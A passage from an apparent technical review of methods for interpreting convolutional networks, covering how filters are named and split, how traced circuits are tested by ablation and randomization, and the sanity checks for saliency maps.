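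Geirhos and colleagues also proved that part of the problem is unavoidable. If one knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, then guessing the midpoint for any other image will be wrong by at most half the range. No other guess has a better guarantee, even if one knows that the function is a neural network, piecewise linear or monotonic. For example, two filters could both respond most to the same picture of a cat's ear, while one also responds at half strength to any triangle and the other does not respond to triangles.

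The theorem shows that optimized images aren't guaranteed to be reliable, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead. The same reasoning applies to the most activating photographs, since they also come from the top of the filter's activation range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside photographs. They note that photographs chosen for high activation can be manipulated too. A sensible further check is to test whether the filter's supposed meaning predicts which photographs from the middle of its range activate it more.

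### Photographs chosen by relevance

A filter may respond most strongly to photographs in which the network makes no use of it. Achtibat and colleagues therefore proposed relevance maximization, or RelMax, which ranks photographs by the filter's relevance to a class score instead of its activation:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_p R_p(x\mid y), \qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\max}(x) = \max_p R_p(x\mid y)$$

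Here $R_p(x\mid y)$ is the filter's relevance at position $p$ when the propagation starts from the score for class $y$. The same filter can have a different set of examples for each class.

Ranking pictures by activation and by relevance can suggest different names for the same filter. Achtibat and colleagues examined the filters that responded to the watermark on the photograph of a safe. Judging by the most activating pictures, these filters seemed to detect white strokes in general, but the most relevant pictures showed that the network mainly used them for white strokes in written characters.

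Which ranking to use depends on the target of the trace. The most activating photographs are more suitable for explaining why a filter responded, because they include cases where the response made no difference to the class. Relevance is better for explaining how the filter affected a class score. But RelMax selects photographs with high relevance, so it leaves out those in which the filter counted against the class, which are at the other end of the ranking. Its selection also depends on the propagation rules, because relevance does.

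Naming filters this way can expose a doubtful decision. For a photograph of a man standing in water, VGG-16 predicted "swimming trunks". Of the five most relevant filters in conv5-3, three responded to the upper body, skin and hair, and two to water. None seemed to respond to the trunks. *LLEXICORP* (2025) builds on methods like CRP, using the relevant filters, their heatmaps and their example images to produce explanations for end users.

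The user study with the black border is the main evidence that such examples help people, because CRP's explanations included photographs chosen by RelMax. Achtibat and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, without requiring any knowledge of AI, and randomly assigned each to one of five methods: CRP, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP or SHAP. All the images had a border. Participants judged whether the border had influenced the prediction, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

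Participants' impressions of an explanation were evidently a poor guide to whether it helped them. CRP led to the most correct answers, but participants rated its explanations the least clear of the five and those from integrated gradients and LRP the clearest. Integrated gradients led to the fewest correct answers, yet participants were about as confident with it (77%) as with CRP (76%).

The reported p-values, all below 0.001, somewhat overstate the strength of the statistical evidence. Achtibat and colleagues say they chose groups of 25 so that the differences would be significant, and if they chose that size after seeing results, the p-values are too low. CRP still leads Grad-CAM, the next-best method, by a large margin, 17 points averaged over the two networks. The task was also easier than naming a filter in a trace, because participants knew in advance which feature to look for.

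### Filters with several meanings

Some filters are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, Dreyer and colleagues found one filter that responds both to printed letters and to orcas, and another that responds both to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. If one of the things a filter responds to dominates its top-ranked photographs, a person may never notice the other.

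Their method, PURE, separates the uses by looking at which lower filters drive the response:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate filter $k$ most.
2. For each image, compute the contribution of every filter $i$ in the layer below, $R_i = A_i\,\partial A_k/\partial A_i$.
3. Group the 100 lists of contributions with k-means, an algorithm that divides them into a chosen number of clusters, each gathered around its own average.
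4. For a new image, compute the same list and assign it to the cluster with the nearest average.

The second step is the same multiplication that gAP performs. The method assumes that unrelated things activate the filter through different lower filters. That is plausible, but different lower filters don't necessarily mean that the things are unrelated, since a filter for one kind of object might use different inputs when the object faces left or right.

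Contributions describe only what drove the filter, so clustering images by contribution is largely unaffected by the rest of each photograph. The images could instead be clustered by the activations of the filter's own layer, but those also reflect everything else in the photograph. For example, one filter responds to vegetation on the horizon, and its images looked dissimilar by activation because some contained airplanes and others boats.

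To compare the two approaches, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the example images and used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the crops were. Clustering by contributions separated the images more clearly than clustering by activations in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, for every number of clusters from two to five. In ResNet-50, splitting the images into two groups made a larger difference for a few hundred of the 2,048 filters, which suggests that most filters are not strongly polysemantic.

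CLIP can separate images even when a filter may be detecting the same thing in them. For example, one filter seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills. Another problem is that k-means returns as many clusters as requested, regardless of how many uses the filter has.

When a filter detects several things, its label is less reliable than its traced contributions. For a photograph of an orca, a gAP split gives the lower filters that drove the filter's response to the orca, whatever else the filter detects. But someone who labels the filter "printed letters" from its top images could wrongly conclude that the network detected text in the photograph. Comparing the split with the clusters from PURE would show which of the things the filter detects produced its response to the photograph.

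PURE doesn't change the network, so the separate uses it finds for a channel exist only as groups of images. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split such a channel into separate channels, one for each use. Their example is channel 1660 in ResNet-50, which matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". They averaged the contributions from the layer below over each class's training images and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. It was 0.47, just below 0.5, the limit under which they called a channel polysemantic.

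To split the channel, they divided its inputs into those mainly relevant to clocks ($P$), those mainly relevant to cauliflowers ($Q$), and the rest ($S$). The original sum is then

$$P + Q + S = (P + S) + (Q + S) - S$$

The first bracket becomes a channel for clocks, and the second becomes a channel for cauliflowers. A third channel subtracts $S$, which would otherwise be counted twice, so the network's output doesn't change.

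Across all the polysemantic channels found in that layer, the new channel for the concept in the image averaged 114% or 125% of the original channel's activation, depending on the concept. The channel for the other concept averaged −9% or −21%. Splitting also improved the optimized images. The image for the original channel 1660 mixed cauliflower patterns with parts of clocks, while the new channels' images showed them more separately, though the clock image still had traces of cauliflower. The method needs class labels to find the two concepts, so it probably works best in late layers.

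Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed the need for labels. They cluster contributions as PURE does, but with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters itself and can leave out ambiguous images. They replace the filter with one subunit per cluster and divide its incoming weights among them. If an input clearly matters more to some clusters than to others, only those clusters' subunits get its weight. Otherwise, all subunits share it equally.

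For example, suppose a filter has weights of 2, 1 and 4 for three inputs. The first input matters mainly to cluster A, the second mainly to cluster B, and the third to both. Subunit A gets the weights (2, 0, 2) and subunit B gets (0, 1, 2), which add up to the original weights. The biases also add up to the filter's bias, so the subunits' values add up to the filter's value before the ReLU. One has to add these values before applying the ReLU, because 5 and −3 should give 2, but setting the −3 to zero first would give 5.

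According to Bağcı and colleagues, the subunits respond to single concepts at least as consistently as those from the best existing methods, including in the large vision model DINOv2. The subunits add up exactly to the original filter, so splitting it doesn't change the network's predictions. But any division of the weights would add up the same way, so the exact sum doesn't guarantee that each subunit has only one meaning.

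### Features spread over many filters

The opposite problem is that several filters may jointly represent one feature, so that none of them makes sense alone. CODEC, the method of Melander and colleagues, looks for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. In ResNet-50, it works like this:

1. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, compute the contribution of every channel in a layer to the top class score, using integrated gradients with ten steps. Add up each channel's contributions over all positions.
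2. Keep only the positive contributions and arrange them in a table, with one row per image and one column per channel.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the table. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each row from a few building blocks, here called modes. A mode is a list of channels with a weight for each.
4. Compare how strongly each mode is present in each image with the image's class.

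If $c$ is one image's list of contributions, the columns of $D$ are the modes, and $z$ gives the amount of each mode, the autoencoder minimizes

$$\lVert c - Dz\rVert^2$$

It sets small values of $z$ to zero, so that each image uses few modes. There are three times as many modes as channels. The reconstruction accounted for 85% of the variance in the contributions, averaged over the layers. Computing the contributions for all 16 blocks took about four hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version based on gradient times activation.

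Contributions were good material for such a decomposition because they were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Melander and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index, which for $d$ channels is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt d - \sum_k |c_k| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2}}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

It is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. For contributions, the index rose with depth.

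The contributions also became more varied with depth, as describing the 1,000 class averages took more independent patterns. Melander and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, a reason why a channel's positive and negative effects go together in early layers and separate later. Edges and textures at nearby positions carry much the same information, so early channels may need both signs to cancel the redundancy, as some cells in the retina do.

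The modes matched classes better than single channels did, although the autoencoder never saw the labels. They also matched classes better than modes computed from activations, especially in the middle layers. To see what a mode detects, Melander and colleagues followed the gradient from the class score to the pixels only through the mode's main channels, then multiplied it by the pixel values. Two modes associated with "violin" picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, even in photographs of other classes.

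Ablation shows whether the network depends on these groups. Melander and colleagues removed the 2% of channels with the most weight in the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", a kind of spider. Accuracy fell greatly for black widows but hardly changed for other classes. When they instead kept only the channels selected using these modes, the network could accurately recognize black widows but not other classes.

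Across many classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels when they came from contribution modes rather than activation modes. The targeting became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks, perhaps because the network starts to represent classes differently there.

These results are strong evidence that the groups matter to the classes. However, the contribution modes came from the same 50,000 validation images that supplied the test images, so the effects could be somewhat smaller on new photographs. The same is true of the activation modes, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than the size of either effect. The contribution modes also leave out negative contributions, so CODEC as used here can't find groups of filters that jointly suppress a class.

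### Checking names against known DNA motifs

Genetics has independent lists of what a filter ought to detect, which are usually not available for photographs. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns, or motifs, and biologists have catalogued many of these motifs along with the cell types in which the proteins are active.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) uses this knowledge to check the filters of a convolutional network. The network takes 512 letters of zebrafish DNA as input and predicts how accessible that stretch is to proteins in 12 types of embryonic cell. It has five convolutional layers with 352 filters in total.

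The researchers first narrowed the filters down to 112. They grouped filters with similar relevance scores into a tree of clusters and tested whether each cluster carried information about differences between cell types beyond what the rest of the layer provided. They tested a smaller cluster only if the larger one containing it had passed, and limited the chance of any false selection to 2.5%.

For each selected filter and cell type, one study took the 500 DNA sequences in which the filter was most relevant and used CRP to find the letters that contributed to the prediction through that filter. One program combined these letters into typical patterns, and another compared the patterns with 1,019 motifs in the JASPAR database. In the first layer, a filter associated with endoderm matched the motif of GATA2, one for the neural crest matched that of TFAP2E, and one for epidermal cells matched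 that of TP73. Each protein has a known role in the corresponding cell type. Across the network, filters for neural cells often matched motifs of the SOX family.

The network never received any motifs in training, so this agreement is better evidence for a filter's name than a person's impression of a few pictures, but it is not proof. The program returns the closest motif for each pattern even if the match is poor, and related proteins often have nearly identical motifs. The DNA sequences for a cell type may also be rich in that cell type's motifs, whichever filter one examines. Running the filters that failed the selection through the same steps would show how much of the agreement comes from the sequences alone. The researchers call the matching descriptive and claim error control only for the selection.

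A simulation in the same study shows why the selection mattered. The researchers built a network in which some filters detected motifs that affected the outcome, while others were shortcuts that the network used even though their motifs had no effect. In one run, five of the eight filters with the highest relevance were shortcuts, and the motifs recovered from them looked as clean as those that affected the outcome.

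## Testing whether the traced filters carry the decision

A trace can correctly identify filters that contributed to the score but leave out most of what produced it. To check for this, one can remove the traced filters to test whether they were necessary, and keep only those filters to test whether they were sufficient. The same set of filters can pass one test and fail the other.

### Removing the set and keeping only the set

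Let $f(S)$ be the target score when the filters in a set $S$ work normally and fixed values replace the output of all the others. With $N$ for all the filters and $\varnothing$ for none, the two results are

$$\text{removal share} = \frac{f(N)-f(N\setminus S)}{f(N)-f(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{keep share} = \frac{f(S)-f(\varnothing)}{f(N)-f(\varnothing)}$$

If the filters' effects simply added up, the two shares would be equal. They come apart when several filters do the same work. Suppose two filters both respond to a dog's ears, with activations $a = b = 2$, and the dog score is

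$$y = 10 - \max(0,\; 6 - 2a - 2b)$$

The maximum stands for a neuron that counts against "dog" unless the ear filters silence it.

| Ear filters working | Input to the neuron | Dog score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −2 | 10 |
| One | 2 | 8 |
| Neither | 6 | 4 |

Removing either filter alone lowers the score by 2, but removing both lowers it by 6, which is more than the 4 expected from adding the separate effects. If both filters' activations were 3 instead of 2, removing either filter alone would not change the score.

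For a trace that found only one of the two filters, the removal share is 2/6, or 33%, and the keep share is 4/6, or 67%. A keep share well above the removal share suggests that filters outside the set can replace those inside it. If the keep share is much lower instead, the set may work only together with filters the trace left out.

The overlapping late-layer filters that gAP drops from its tree are likely to be redundant in this way. Testing such a group requires removing the dropped filters along with the one that the tree shows.

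Bau, Zhu and colleagues used both tests in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), on a VGG-16 trained to recognize scenes. Removing the 20 conv5-3 filters that mattered most for "ski resort" left the network barely able to tell ski resorts from other scenes, while keeping only those 20 of the layer's 512 filters reduced accuracy on that class only slightly. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos trained networks in a way that discouraged units from responding mainly to one class, and found that this need not reduce accuracy. So the fact that a filter responds mainly to dogs is poor evidence that the network needs it to recognize dogs.

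### A protocol

A convincing test of a traced set has several parts:

1. **Separate images.** Choose the filters on one group of images and test them on another. A trace of a single photograph has no second group, so its test applies to that photograph only. Repeating the trace and the test on many photographs shows how well the method works in general.
2. **Random sets.** Draw sets with the same number of filters in each layer as the traced set. The layers have to match because damage to an early filter spreads to everything above it. If the traced set does more damage than all of 99 random sets, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100. It is worth drawing a second batch from filters that were about as active, since zeroing an inactive filter does nothing.
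3. **Several replacement values.** Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list zero, the average over a dataset, and the activation from a different input as the usual choices. The choice matters most when keeping only the set. Zeroing 496 of a layer's 512 filters may make the score collapse even if the other 16 carried the evidence.
4. **A curve over set size.** Measure both shares for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more filters, and plot the random sets on the same axes. At a single size, the traced set may look good only because almost any set that large would do.
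5. **The score as well as the accuracy.** Accuracy changes only when another class overtakes the right one. A score can fall by half without that happening, particularly if the intervention lowers the scores of the other classes too.

### gAP's tests on VGG-16

Cheng and colleagues ran a version of each test. For the keep-only test, they built the tree for the predicted class, kept the top $k$ filters at every split, and classified the images with the reduced network. With $k = 16$, its accuracy was close to the original network's, and the two networks predicted the same class for almost every image.

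The reduced network may still include many of the filters in the earlier layers. It keeps 16 filters in conv5-3, which is 3% of that layer. But tracing back from each of them can select 16 filters in conv4-3, for up to 256 of the 512 there, and tracing back from those can make up to 4,096 selections among the 256 filters of conv3-3. The selections will often overlap, so the actual numbers of filters are probably lower. Still, the result is better evidence that a few filters suffice in conv5-3 than that a few suffice in the earlier layers.

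Starting the tree from the predicted class's score also makes the reduced network more likely to agree with the full one. A tree built from the cat score keeps filters that support "cat" and discards many that support "dog", so the reduced network would tend to answer "cat" whether or not it preserved the original computation. One could check this by building the tree from the second-ranked class instead. If the reduced network then switches to that class, much of the agreement came from how the filters were selected.

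For the removal test, Cheng and colleagues ablated each method's top 5, 10, 15 or 20 filters and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy fell further with the filters from gAP than with those from conductance, internal influence, gradient times activation or LRP. They attribute this to gAP passing contributions down only from the important filters, which reduces interference from the rest.

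The comparison with gradient times activation is the most informative, because gAP does the same multiplication at each step. The two methods give identical rankings for a class score split over conv5-3, so any difference must come from lower layers. There, gAP measures what a filter adds to the selected filters above it, while gradient times activation measures its net effect through all routes. The comparison therefore gives some support to following selected branches.

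As in the Neuron Shapley experiments, though, the drop in accuracy may come from early filters that all classes need. Measuring the scores of other classes would show whether it does. Neither of gAP's experiments includes random sets, so they also don't show how accurate the network would be if the same number of filters in each layer were kept or removed at random.

### Circuits in convolutional networks

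A circuit is a connected set of components that carries out some behavior. Several studies of circuits in image classifiers have used stricter controls than gAP's.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, score connections much as gAP does, multiplying a filter's activation by the gradient of the overall size of a next-layer filter's response and averaging the result over example images. They then choose a fixed number of filters per layer, going back and forth through the layers until the choice stops changing. With 100 photographs of cars and five filters per layer, the method recovered all four units of a car-detecting circuit that other researchers had found by hand in InceptionV1.

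To test the method where they knew the right answer, they made images that combine two objects on a neutral background, with labels such as "tabby-pajama". They trained InceptionV1 further to recognize 20 such pairs and looked for the circuit of each single object, using 25 images per object. Then they cut the circuit:

1. Run the network normally and save its activations.
2. Zero the circuit's filters in the first of the layers under study and run the network again.
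3. In the next layer, restore every filter outside the circuit to its saved value, so that only the signal along the circuit is missing.

Removing the tabby circuit should lower accuracy on the classes that include a tabby but not on the others. As expected, accuracy on classes with the removed object fell sharply, while accuracy on the rest rose slightly because the network stopped predicting the affected classes by mistake. Removing random filters or the filters with the largest weights had a negligible effect. Removing the most active filters had a clear effect, but a much smaller one than removing the circuit.

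When the researchers cut the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it still recognized the loafer, spreading its predictions about evenly over all the classes that include one. This is stronger evidence that the network needs the circuit to recognize sports cars than a drop in accuracy alone, because general damage would also have impaired its recognition of the loafer. It doesn't show that the circuit is sufficient, since the researchers didn't run it by itself. The network also had to learn artificial pairs of objects, and circuits for objects in ordinary photographs may be harder to separate.

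The same study used circuits to make the image-text model CLIP less easily misled by writing in images. CLIP had to tell red traffic lights from green ones in pictures with the name of the wrong color written on them. Removing a circuit for text, found with 50 images, cut only 6% of the connections in one layer and raised accuracy from 3% to 87%. The researchers tried three layers and several circuit sizes, so the best result may be somewhat optimistic if they picked it on the test images.

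*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) finds circuits without gradients. The method starts from filters that are unusually active on an image, zeroes each one, and records which filters in the next layer lose the most activation. A connection counts only if the two filters also share enough of the photographs that activate them most. The table gives the average class score for 100 ImageNet images in four convolutional networks.

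| Filters set to zero | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| The image's circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| As many random filters | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| As many filters outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits lowered the score by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for random filters and 1.6 for filters from outside the circuits. (The paper reports 1.74 for the last figure, but its scores give 1.60.) Part of this large gap may be due to activation alone, because every circuit starts from filters whose activation ranks in the top 1% across the dataset, whereas many random filters would have been barely active on the image. A control that removed equally active filters would show how much the connections contribute to the gap.

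Kwon and colleagues treat the last row as a test of whether the circuits are complete. But for that row they removed only as many filters from outside the circuits as the circuits contain, and left the rest working. A keep-only test would remove every filter outside the circuits.

They also removed and restored connections in the last block of ResNet-50 in order of importance, using both their own scores, which come from actual ablations, and the gradient-based scores of Rajaram and colleagues. The gradient-based scores gave slightly steeper curves, so at least in that block, they ranked connections no worse than the ablation scores did.

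In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) ran the most careful keep-only test, extracting a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes. They ranked the network's weights with a version of gradient times activation and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero until accuracy fell below a chosen limit. To test a circuit, they used it to compute the score of its own class and took the other 999 scores from the full network, so the pruning did not weaken the competing classes.

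The researchers measured performance as the share of the class's images that the network recognizes, minus the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the class. On 30 new images per class, the circuits averaged 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network, so they kept 90.9% of its performance. The stopping rule largely determines that percentage, so the amount removed before reaching the limit is more informative. It averaged 45.3% of the weights, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, which left more than half of the network in a typical circuit. The researchers also fitted one extra number per circuit to correct for a general shift in its output.

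Here the decision appears less concentrated than gAP's top-16 result suggests. One test counts zeroed weights and the other counts removed filters, but the stricter measure may also explain part of the difference.

### How much the set depends on the example images

The components traced for a class can change with the choice of example images. Cirillo and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with the effect of small changes in the threshold for including a component.

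Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial guarantee. They wrap a procedure around any method that selects filters from example images:

1. Leave out each image with probability $p$, run the selection on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Keep a filter if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a statistical test to allow for sampling error.
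3. Exclude a filter if it is absent from more than that share.
4. Make no decision about the remaining filters, and leave them out of the circuit.

The decisions to keep or exclude filters then stay the same after up to $r$ changes to the image set, where a change means adding, deleting or replacing one image:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For the main vision experiments, $p$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.95. The fraction is then 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 images per class. Setting $p$ to 0.99 raises $r$ to 59, but a run would then contain half an image on average. With 1,000 images per class, this larger guarantee worked well. The procedure takes little compute because the program can score each image once and reuse the scores. For one class in ResNet-101, it took 2.4 seconds instead of 1.0.

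A guarantee for one changed image doesn't extend to a new sample of 50. In 40 repetitions with different random deletions, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973, measured as the number of filters two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. But all 40 repetitions used the same images. Anani and colleagues provide more relevant evidence by repeating the search on other image collections, where certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than ordinary ones did.

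A filter can also be stable without being important. For "digital watch", the filters that the procedure left undecided mostly responded to hands and wrists, which suggests that it can exclude accidental features. It can't exclude those that appear in nearly every picture. If almost all the photographs of crocodiles show water, a filter for water will appear in almost every run and be certified.

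The clearest measurement with fresh images comes from transformers, not convolutional networks. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits made of connections instead of neurons. They erased the object from each photograph, filled in the gap, and recorded the network's activations on the altered picture. They then replaced the signal on each connection in turn with its value from that picture, and kept the connections where this lowered the class score too much.

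The search was run 20 times for each class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. Circuits for the same class had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, so two of equal size shared 75% to 89% of their connections. Overlap rose steadily as the sample size increased from 8 photographs to 128.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that partly different circuits perform the same function. The improvement with larger samples suggests that some of the variation is sampling error. One could test for redundancy by removing the connections unique to each of two circuits, first separately and then together. If the circuits are redundant, removing both sets together should reduce performance more than the two separate removals combined, as with the two ear filters.

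Overlap figures also need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $q$ of the components have an expected overlap of about $q/(2-q)$. This is 0.05 for sets with 10% of the components but 0.54 for sets with 70%, which means that large circuits can look stable because of chance overlap alone.

### How failure shows

When a traced set of filters fails the test, it is often because a random set does just as well. Żukowska and colleagues found this in a vision transformer with edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of each connection from a single gradient. Keeping only the top-ranked connections gave accuracy close to that of keeping random ones. Integrated gradients did better, and the team's own slower search recovered nearly all the accuracy with under 10% of the connections. Gradients may well be more reliable in VGG-16,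 which has no attention layers, but the result shows why a gradient-based ranking should be compared with a random set.

Random sets can also account for part of an effect. The same researchers used weapon circuits to make a CLIP model less likely to match harmless pictures with captions that had weapon words inserted. Weakening weapon-related signals along the "assault rifle" circuit lowered the rate of such matches from 11.7% to 5.2%. As a control, they did the same along random connections, which lowered the rate to 9.1%, a drop about 40% as large.

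If random sets match the traced set at one size, comparing them at other sizes helps to explain why. If the traced sets beat random ones at small sizes but only match them at large sizes, the larger traced sets probably contain the right filters plus many that don't matter. If they match at every size, the ranking carries little information about the target, or the replacement values damage the network so badly that no set can do well.

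If the set of filters changes with the sample of images, that alone doesn't show that either set is wrong. To test further, one can split the images in half, trace each half, and test both sets on a third group. If both pass, the network probably has several filters that do the same job, and the trace should present them as alternatives. If each set works only on the images used to trace it, the trace reflects details of the sample.

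If the kept filters are much more or much less accurate than the full network, they don't reproduce its decisions. In experiments by Anani and colleagues, the full ResNet-101 recognized 78% of the images from 100 ImageNet classes, while the certified circuits recognized 95%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool standard classifiers, the full network recognized 7% and the circuits 94%. In both tests, the circuits avoided most of the network's mistakes, which they would have repeated if they had reproduced its decisions.

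The explanation is probably that each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100% on the crocodile pictures. The results on ImageNet-O support this explanation. Its pictures show objects outside the 1,000 classes, so none of them contains the class counted as correct, yet the circuits scored 98%. The ImageNet test also reused the images that the researchers had used to find the circuits. Running every circuit on pictures of other classes and subtracting the false alarms, as Andrade and Konkle did, would show how much of the gain is real.

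## Testing whether the maps depend on the trained weights

A randomization test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers. The network can then no longer recognize anything, so an explanation of its decisions should change too. Some popular methods still produce nearly the same map, which means that the map depends mainly on the input image. The test detects these methods. It takes less work than ablation but establishes less, because a method that assigned contributions at random would pass.

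### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests. The first, cascading randomization, works through the network from the top:

1. Compute the map for an image and a class on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values and compute the map for the same class again.
3. Continue downwards, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights remain.
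4. At every stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can do this only by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of the normally trained network, the maps can't reflect what the normally trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

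One measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the values in each map and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the maps are unrelated. Another measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch.

On Inception v3 and several smaller networks, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. With signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with absolute values it stayed higher. The bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks had been randomized.

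The bird remains visible because these methods multiply by the input. A black pixel gets zero whatever its gradient, so a white digit on a black background shows up even if the gradients are random numbers. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map. Gradient times activation has the same weakness inside the network, where the lower filter's activations take the place of the pixels.

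The original result for guided backpropagation was partly due to a software error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. But with their own code, randomizing the last layer still left the maps unchanged.

### Why later layers can stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues found that many other methods, including some versions of relevance propagation, also fail this test, and they traced much of the failure to a property of matrix products.

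The z⁺ rule divides each neuron's relevance among the positive contributions from below. One can write the shares between two layers as a matrix with a column for each upper neuron. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. Passing relevance down through several layers multiplies their matrices together. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and that every matrix is

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

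The table shows what happens if all the relevance starts at one top neuron or at the other.

| Layers passed | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size, because every new column is an average of the old ones and so lies between them. After five layers, the result hardly depends on where the relevance started. The product is then close to a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^{T}$, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector $c$. For any starting relevance $v$,

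$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{T}v)$$

The bracket is a single number, so changing $v$ can make the map stronger, weaker or negative, but can't move relevance from one place to another.

Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for an infinite product of non-negative matrices if the matrices converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, but the product can converge quickly. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, it converged to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

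Negative entries can prevent the convergence. With the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

in every layer, the two starting points lead to (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) after three layers, which are still at right angles. This example is unusually favorable, and matrices with only slightly negative entries still converged in the simulation.

To measure convergence, the researchers sent pairs of random relevance vectors backwards through trained networks and computed how similar their directions became. The α–β rule in the table weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β.

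| Rule | Covered by the theorem | Measured convergence |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ (also used by deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation) | Yes | Strong |
| α–β with α = 2, β = 1 | No | Strong |
| α–β with α = 5, β = 4 | No | Considerable on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
| Basic rule with the bias included | No | None |
| DeepLIFT | No | None |

The basic rule avoids this convergence because it gives gradient times activation, so gAP's contributions avoid it too. DeepLIFT avoids it by letting positive and negative relevance affect each other. In a test without this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged. The theorem doesn't cover the gamma rule, which can have negative entries, but the rule approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows and would then converge too.

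The usual settings for VGG-16 apply the z⁺ rule only in the convolutional layers. With very similar settings, randomizing the weights changed the maps mostly by brightening or dimming parts of the same image structure. The fully connected layers could still affect which regions stood out, but not which details stood out within them.

A CRP graph that masks every layer avoids much of this, since each split crosses only one layer. The heatmaps for its filters are affected more, because relevance must still pass through every layer between the filter and the pixels. Two conv5-3 filters that fire at the same place could get similar heatmaps even if they detect different things.

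The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass and is therefore not a matrix product. Earlier theoretical work found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a similar explanation under milder assumptions and extends it to relevance propagation. It attributes the stable maps to an alignment with the input that builds up across layers, and predicts that the maps will change if the randomization destroys this alignment.

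The clearest evidence against the z⁺ rule comes from a VGG-16 with its trained weights intact. The rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a photograph showing both animals. Across 200 images, maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because most test photographs contain only one kind of object, so a map that just outlines it looks right.

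### Why a map may rightly stay the same

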